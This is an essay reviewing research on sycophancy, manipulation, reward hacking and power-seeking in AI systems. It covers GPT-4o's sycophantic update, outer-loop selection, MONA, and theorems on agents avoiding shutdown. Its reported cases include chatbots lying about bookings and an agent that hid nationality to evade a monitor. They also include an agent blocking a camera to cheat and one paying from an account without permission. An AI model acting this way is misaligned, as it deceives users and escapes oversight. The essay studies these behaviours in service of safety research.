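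Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better and often reduced the harm, but it was not reliable. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

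The experiment is dated, and its models were small even for 2024, so its exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did behave similarly. The experiment also could not show how many real people reward this kind of behaviour. Evidence about real users came the following year.

### Approval from real users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April.

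The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

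OpenAI missed the problem before release. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. User approval had also helped to train the model, so the A/B test had the same bias as the reward. OpenAI recovered within days because it looked at more than approval and could still go back to the old model.

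Commercial aims may have contributed. The news site The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, wrote that the share of users who returned daily and weekly had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. Competition gives a company more reason to raise that share, but a company without rivals would also want its customers to come back.

Some users became very attached to GPT-4o, and their protests saved it from retirement once. When OpenAI later announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them protested again. As with the imaginary chatbot whose users protest, this does not show that the model sought to survive.

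Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran a cleaner test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained Llama models to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a message. They released three versions that differed only in how much this reward counted, and each received at least a million prompts from real users. The version with a small weight on this reward earned 9.7% more hearts than the version without it, and the version with a larger weight earned 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as hearts rose, though helpfulness fell only slightly in the version with the small weight.

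The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. With too much optimisation, models began to end their messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart when they close a conversation, so the models had probably learned to prompt one. The influence on people was small, but developers didn't intend it and real users responded to it.

Other studies suggest that approval is a poor guide because agreeing with people can also change them, and they may approve of the result. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and had more trust in the model's competence and morals. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes earlier research in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair their relationships.

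Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

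Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. This supports the concern that training on approval can favour harmful influence. It does not prove that Claude's training did so, because the study was observational and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Some people may also want to defer to an adviser, and this reliance may grow with use.

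About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, a much smaller share than the 2% of users who were gullible in the 2024 experiment. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting weakened when they made gullible users fewer than 2% of the total, but it is still unknown whether training on real feedback would produce such targeting.

### Persuasion and manipulation

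Changing someone's mind is often legitimate. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking is trying to change what a patient does, and a good news feed changes its readers' beliefs by informing them. Carroll and colleagues use incentives, intent, covertness and harm to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence, though they don't settle on a single definition.

Covertness is the clearest difference, because people usually know when someone is trying to persuade them and can resist. The booking chatbot that hid its own failure by raising doubts about a trip was covert in this sense. A recommender is harder to judge because its users see every post it recommends but do not know why it chose those posts, which is also true of harmless recommendations.

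Harm is difficult to measure because people change anyway, so comparing them with their earlier selves proves little. It is better to compare them with how they would have changed without the system, but nobody can observe that directly. Influence can also be questionable without being harmful. For example, changing the default on an organ donation form gets many more people to register, partly because they don't make the effort to opt out. Some people consider this a benefit, while others object that it bypasses people's own judgement.

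Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system reliably adapts its behaviour to achieve an effect, which does not require conscious aims. The simulated recommender is a fairly clear case, since it pushed left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions and left the centrist alone. The bubbly Llama model is a less clear case, because the same closing phrase could be a habit that training happened to reward.

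People's ratings of a system can't establish whether it has manipulated them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen the inferior option, a fivefold rise in the odds would bring that to 56%.

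Counting a model's attempts at manipulation isn't enough either. The same paper describes a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues, which found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Researchers also have to look at what happens to people afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found that some users had sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, with one comment being "it wasn't me". Users can give a thumbs-up straight away, but a developer learns of later regret only if they come back and mention it.

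## Short-sighted optimisation and outer loops that reward influence

Training every AI system to optimise greedily, meaning only for its next step, looks like a simple safeguard, but an outer loop can undo it. A feed trained only to get the next click has little to gain from slowly changing its users. However, a short-sighted learner like this often sits inside an outer loop, a slower process that selects on longer-run results.

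### Changing the inputs instead of predicting them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. If a crash-warning system trained on summer driving is used on snowy roads, its inputs change because of the weather, so the shift is not auto-induced. If its warnings help drivers avoid crashes, the system has changed its own inputs, and the change is desirable.

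Other shifts are less welcome. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could drive away the users who are hardest to predict, which changes who its users are. It could also narrow the remaining users' interests, which changes what a given user clicks on. Either would raise its score without making it better at recommending news.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, the incentive to drive users away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others. It may be hidden from a recommender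 that learns only from the next click. A recommender that learns from longer-term results may still not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show only whether an incentive is present.

### Two tests of short-sightedness

A learner that ignores an incentive may lack the ability to act on it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two very simple tasks, which they call unit tests, in which acting on a revealed incentive is easy. A learner fails if it gives up some of its present score to improve its future inputs.

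In the first test, the learner guesses two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. y₁ has mean 0 and variance sσ², where s is a hidden state that is either 0 or 1, so y₁ is always exactly 0 when s is 0. The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best guess for both numbers at any single step is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, s will be 0 at the next step, which makes the next y₁ perfectly predictable.

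A guess of c for y₂ has an expected squared error of 1 + c². Guessing just above 0.5 instead of 0 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error, but it removes an expected error of σ² at the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has an expected error of 2 per step, and one that always guesses just above 0.5 for y₂ has about 1.25. The trick lowers the average error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25, but a learner has a reason to use it only if it takes the next step into account.

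The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation counts as failure here, because a learner that maximises only the current round's reward should defect. One that cooperates gives up reward now for a better position later.

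Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests almost every time.

### How selection made the learners fail

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still short-sighted, and the loss and rewards were unchanged. But when the population was large and selection was frequent, learners often failed both tests.

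One possible reason is that the outer loop covers a longer period than the learner does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which maximised the total reward across rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. It also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one round.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it ranked the learners after every round on that round's reward alone. The other reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its current reward tends to be higher.

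Suppose five learners all cooperate, and then one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so selection replaces one of the others with a copy of the defector. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because its predecessor cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. The worst learner is now a defector, and selection replaces it with another defector, so defection does not spread. A round later, both defectors earn −1/2, and selection begins to replace them with cooperators.

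The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, so it kept only an average of what each move had earned. When defecting has the better average, the learner defects repeatedly. Every defection after the first earns −1/2, so the average falls until cooperating looks better again. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time, so setting the weight on future rewards to zero did not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. This happened only with a special starting position, and without it the learner always learned to defect.

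### Context swapping and the simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then lowers its own reward and raises the reward of whichever learner arrives next. Population-based training compares learners with one another, so a learner that helps the next arrival is less likely to be copied.

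In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run.

Context swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender tried to predict which article each user would click on. Users became more interested in whatever type of article it put at the top. They also used the service more if the top article matched their interests.

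Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, which selects recommenders for accuracy. Users in this simulation change regardless of what the recommender does, so the experiment could only show whether selection makes them change more. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

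Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, because a more accurate recommender might change its users more simply by being better at showing them what they like. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more change than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

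Context swapping probably failed here because the copies of the environment become less alike as their users change. A recommender that suits one audience may do badly when it moves to another. Real audiences also differ, so a developer could not expect the method to work on a real news feed.

These experiments show that selection can undo short-sightedness without any change to the score, but not how often this happens in practice. Krueger and colleagues designed the unit tests so that a tiny change in behaviour would bring a benefit at the next step, and the failures depended on large populations and frequent selection.

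### Outer loops around current models

Developers of language models also select on results that take longer to appear than a single reply. OpenAI describes testing many small training changes separately, combining those that help, and running the combined model through a set of tests. If it looks better than the current model, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring their ratings and usage patterns. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Such repeated testing also selects among models with different motives.

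Suppose one chatbot answers questions fully and earns an average rating of 8 out of 10 per reply. Another leaves part of each question unanswered, so it earns only 7, but its users come back twice as often. Training on the ratings of single replies favours the first chatbot. A company that chooses between the finished chatbots by how often users return will release the second. The company has then selected for an effect on people's habits, even if neither chatbot represented that effect as a goal.

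OpenAI faced a similar choice before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version labelled "HH" became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it.

A high return rate can also mean that a product is good. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong says the company tracks returning users for this reason. A developer who measures only immediate reactions will miss harm that appears later, and OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback for the sycophantic update. However, selecting models based on users' later behaviour may reward them for shaping that behaviour. One way to avoid both problems is to use later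 effects to reject bad models, but not to choose the model that scores highest on them. This still selects on those effects to some extent, and more so if the developer repeats it many times.

Choosing among a few candidates every few months selects much less strongly than choosing often from a large population. It is unlikely to produce a complicated strategy for influencing users that no candidate already had, but it can favour a tendency that ordinary training has produced, such as flattery.

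Some developers now update their models much more often. The coding tool company Cursor turns users' interactions with its Composer agent into training rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. Earlier versions have already affected the habits and code of the users each new version learns from.

daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* summarises the results. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But some models learned to issue broken commands, which let them avoid negative rewards. Others asked unnecessary questions to put off making an edit. These hacks affected what the developers could score, though they are no evidence that Composer learned to change its users over the long term.

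Memory gives a model another way to affect its own later inputs. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), ChatGPT's default model draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. A flattering answer in one chat can therefore become part of the model's input in a later one. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Users can correct or delete memories, or use temporary chats, which don't use memories or add to them.

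Memory carries effects forward without selecting anything, so it is not an outer loop by itself. It becomes part of one if a developer keeps the versions whose long-term users are the most active.

### Feedback loops that optimise without training

A model can also optimise over several steps while its weights stay fixed. It acts, and the consequences enter its context window (the text it can take into account) before it acts again. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this process in-context reward hacking if both the stated objective and some harmful side effect are higher at the end than at the start.

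In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news topics in the style of various news outlets. Another model judged whether each new tweet was more engaging than the previous best, and GPT-4 started its next attempt from the winner. Over about ten rounds, the tweets became more engaging and also more toxic. One series began by reporting a fatal crowd crush in Seoul and asking for prayers, and ended by blaming the country's leaders and warning readers that their own city could be next.

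Competition among four tweeting agents also made their tweets more toxic, but a single agent's tweets became more toxic even without rivals. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Among three Claude 3 models, the larger ones produced a stronger effect.

A second experiment gave agents 144 simulated tasks and made some of their commands fail. The agents tended to violate the user's implicit limits more seriously after more errors. In one task, an agent had to send money to someone. Because the account did not contain enough, the agent looked for the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without permission, gaining control over money that the user had not given it.

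The evidence that the loops made agents more successful is weaker for these tasks than for the tweets. Pan measured the agents' helpfulness as a running total as the number of errors rose, so it could not fall. The total shows that agents completed some tasks despite errors, but not that each further error improved their results. The models are also old, other models did the judging, and the tools and the tweets' readers were simulated. However, Pan points out that feedback loops later led to misbehaviour in two real products, Grok and Codex.

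A model trained on single replies can still be used to optimise over many steps. If it can follow an instruction to make a tweet more engaging than the last one, anyone who repeats the instruction creates a loop that optimises for engagement. Developers who test only single replies will not find out what that loop does.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A completely short-sighted agent would be of little use for long tasks, where early steps often bring no reward of their own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

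At step t, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the weight on the future. A MONA agent maximises only r(t) + A(t), where A(t) is the overseer's approval of the current action. The overseer must give this approval without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but training rewards each step only if the overseer can see why it might help.

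Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, with the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, and code that passed them without solving the task. MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

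In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

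The monitor may have had little to do with the model's behaviour in the loan experiment, even though the model appears to have learned to evade it. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

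The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the published data for one version of this experiment. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

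### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA depends on approval that is not based on real outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the reward that followed when a fixed copy of a model made the final decision. The agent soon learned to use its tone to influence that copy, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A coding agent can still hard-code the expected answers, and a chatbot can still flatter a user in a single reply. So MONA would not have removed the reward for flattery in GPT-4o's training.

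The main drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have taught the program not to play it.

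Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and limited in their uses to need it. That advice may not apply to more capable agents with more access to the world.

Good approval may also be hard to produce. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained with these models never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely do a task has little chance to cheat at it, so the result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

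MONA removes the reward for multi-step influence from training, but the developer may reintroduce it when selecting between trained agents. A developer that trains ten MONA agents and releases the one with the best results on month-long projects is selecting on outcomes that the overseer was not allowed to use. Doing this once is weak selection, but if the developer repeatedly copies the winner, trains it further and chooses again, the procedure starts to resemble population-based training, which made short-sighted learners fail in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. To keep the benefit of MONA, the developer would have to select agents the way it trains them, by judging whether their steps make sense before looking at the results.

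## Power as a useful means to many goals

Influence helps with almost any goal, so an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to gain it whatever its score depends on. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. A recommender, by contrast, has a reason to change its users only if its score depends on them.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed in 2012 that a few instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the usual form of the argument, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued for a version of it in 2008. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A robot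 whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on until the coffee arrives.

Bostrom also holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If so, people cannot infer an AI system's final goals from its intelligence, but they may still be able to predict some of the means it would use. This reasoning does not depend on competition, because an agent built by the world's only developer would have the same reason to avoid shutdown.

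Some critics reply that humans seek power because of how they evolved, and that AI systems have a different history. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) answers that the argument depends on what power is useful for, not on AI systems resembling humans. Carlsmith takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to prevent power-seeking and may find it fairly easy to train away.

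### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of the thesis. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent maximises its total reward, with future rewards weighted by γ, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected total.

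In this theory, an agent has power if it can achieve many different goals. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent can obtain starting from s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. E is the average over many reward functions, each representing a goal the agent might have.

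For example, suppose an agent can choose between shutdown, which it can never leave, and a waiting state. From the waiting state it can move to A, B or C, where it stays forever. The reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The average reward of shutdown is 1/2, so its power is 1/2. From the waiting state, the agent can pick the best of A, B and C. The expected maximum of n such numbers is n/(n+1), so the power of the waiting state is 3/4.

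A very patient agent, with γ close to 1, chooses almost entirely by the reward of the state it ends up in, so it avoids shutdown unless shutdown has the highest reward of the four end states. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal three times in four. A completely short-sighted agent, with γ = 0, compares only shutdown and the waiting state. Each is better half the time, so in this example the agent has no tendency to avoid shutdown.

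### What "most reward functions" means

In their main results, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states, so they do not need to assume that rewards are uniform or independent. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 24 ways to distribute these numbers. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in 6 of them, so a patient agent avoids shutdown in the other 18.

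The general result is about an agent that maximises its long-run average reward and could end up in any of several states. For any one of these states, such as shutdown, and for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states make it optimal to end up elsewhere as to end up there. If the agent has at least two alternatives, then for some reward functions strictly more rearrangements make it optimal to end up elsewhere. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where most reward functions in this sense make it optimal not to die immediately, although few of them resemble the game's normal score.

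"Most" therefore refers to a count of rearrangements, not to the goals that developers are likely to give an agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

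Keeping options open can also be harmless. An agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because it cannot undo the damage.

Even within the theory, the option with more power is not always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but the more powerful route is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. That route leads to more end states, but it is a detour for an agent that can also reach its highest-reward state by the other route.

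### How the count can change the answer

The three-in-four result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states and how likely each reward is. The table shows what happens to a patient agent when only one assumption changes.

| Version of the example | How often avoiding shutdown is optimal | Average attainable value: staying on / shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original: A, B and C against one shutdown state | 3/4 | 3/4 / 1/2 |
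| A, B and C count as a single state | 1/2 | 1/2 / 1/2 |
| Shutdown counts as six states, and the agent can pick one | 1/3 | 3/4 / 6/7 |
| A, B and C have rewards between 0 and 1/2 only | 3/8 | 3/8 / 1/2 |

The agent may work the same way in all four versions. In the last version, developers have ruled out high rewards for staying on, and an agent with a goal drawn at random from this range usually accepts shutdown.

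*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a similar change as an objection, replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

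Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems then have two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, including how an agent responds to shutdown.

The second option is more plausible, and it undermines the count but not the informal argument. An agent that wants to cure a disease has no reason to prefer counting one sheep over another in Dreamland, because no state there contains a cure. If its goal concerns the outside world, staying active usually helps, however many states a modeller assigns to shutdown. The prediction then depends on the agent having that kind of goal, which the theorem does not show.

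### Agents that are trained and imperfect

Real agents rarely find optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power does not depend on optimality. They call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if rearranging its settings, such as its reward function, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that each setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead elsewhere, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it.

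In the Pac-Man example, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. A program that always chooses death, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The argument also does not apply to an agent too weak to reach the other outcomes. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its rewards could not send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power. In 2022 they considered such agents harmless mainly because the agents could not yet learn complicated enough behaviour. That is less reassuring now that agents can learn more complicated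 behaviour.

The settings must also affect final outcomes, not just individual moves. Suppose only one of five moves keeps an agent alive. If the agent favours a random move, it will usually die, even though death removes all its later options.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address another gap by accounting for how training shapes an agent's goals instead of drawing them at random. They consider all the goals that would explain the agent's behaviour in training. For example, an agent trained on the game CoinRun always found the coin at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

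Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states does not change how well a goal fits the training data. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states it could keep revisiting, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states, the minimum is again 3/4.

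This result takes training into account, but it assumes that training has no effect on the agent's attitude to the new states. Krakovna and Kramar list as a simplification their assumption that the agent learns a goal chosen at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that the agent cannot return to any familiar state and has never encountered the shutdown state. The last assumption would fail if developers included shutdown in training. In practice, agents also generalise from similarities between old and new situations, as the CoinRun agent did when it headed for the end of the level, so the goal they learn can be wrong but is not random.

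### Which options give more power?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much of the thesis holds without assumptions about rewards at each step. Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a branching sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility. Tarsney draws the utilities at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, does not rule out any pattern of utilities, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

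A position in the tree gives an agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it could bring about. Tarsney defines power by comparing these sets. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. (An agent that doesn't care about the extra lotteries picks between the two positions at random.) If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get it.

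This supports several items on Bostrom's list. If an agent survives, it can usually get roughly the same outcome as being destroyed by doing nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. Free information does the same, since the agent can ignore it. Money or computing power may do so too, although Tarsney regards this as more of an idealisation.

In most real choices, though, each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney widens the definition by allowing the outcomes in one set to swap places before the comparison. This gives weaker results, and many pairs of options still can't be ranked.

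Tarsney proves that no definition can remove this problem completely. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. A lever lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the shield, which it uses to rule out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 with the lever. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the shield and 1/2 with the lever.

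So predicting which of two options a random agent is more likely to choose requires knowing more about how its goals arise. Any ranking of options by power must either leave out such pairs or sometimes fail to predict what agents choose.

The difficulty matters less when an agent could gain almost complete control. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can get the one it likes best, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power would therefore tempt most such agents, unless they expect to do very well without it or to lose a lot by seeking it. We can predict much less from the thesis in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky.

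If there were only one developer, no race would push it to hand over control. But if its agents ran much of the economy and no other systems could check them, they might be closer to near-absolute power, and the argument would apply to them more strongly.

One agent can have power without leaving others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each friend then has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. An AI system that defers to people could therefore have many options without taking any away from them.

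### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

An agent may find power useful and still not pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Someone who says that an AI system "has an incentive" to gain resources may mean that having them would help it, or that trying to get them would be rational, and only the second gives us reason to expect it to try.

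The prediction can change a lot if avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward. In the earlier example, avoiding shutdown was optimal for 75% of random goals. If it lowers the agent's average reward by 0.25, perhaps because the agent must spend effort guarding its power supply, that figure falls to about 50%. If it lowers average reward by 0.5, the figure falls to about 27%.

A common reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. This objection is fair when those desires are completely unknown. But if people know the agent has a goal in the outside world, they can estimate how much time or money a plan would take away from that goal, and greater ability may well reduce that amount.

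Gallow considers a superintelligent agent with random desires and asks which choices it is likely to make. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For instance, if the agent only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery.

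This seems to conflict with Tarsney's result about survival, but Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent can reproduce the effects of its own destruction by doing nothing. Gallow accepts that, in particular decisions, surviving may also keep options open. They disagree less about the mathematics than about how many real decisions are like this.

Goal preservation is also in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue it. This argument is less convincing for an agent that plans ahead, because while it still has a goal, it can foresee that abandoning the goal would make it less likely to be achieved.

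### From pursuing power to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

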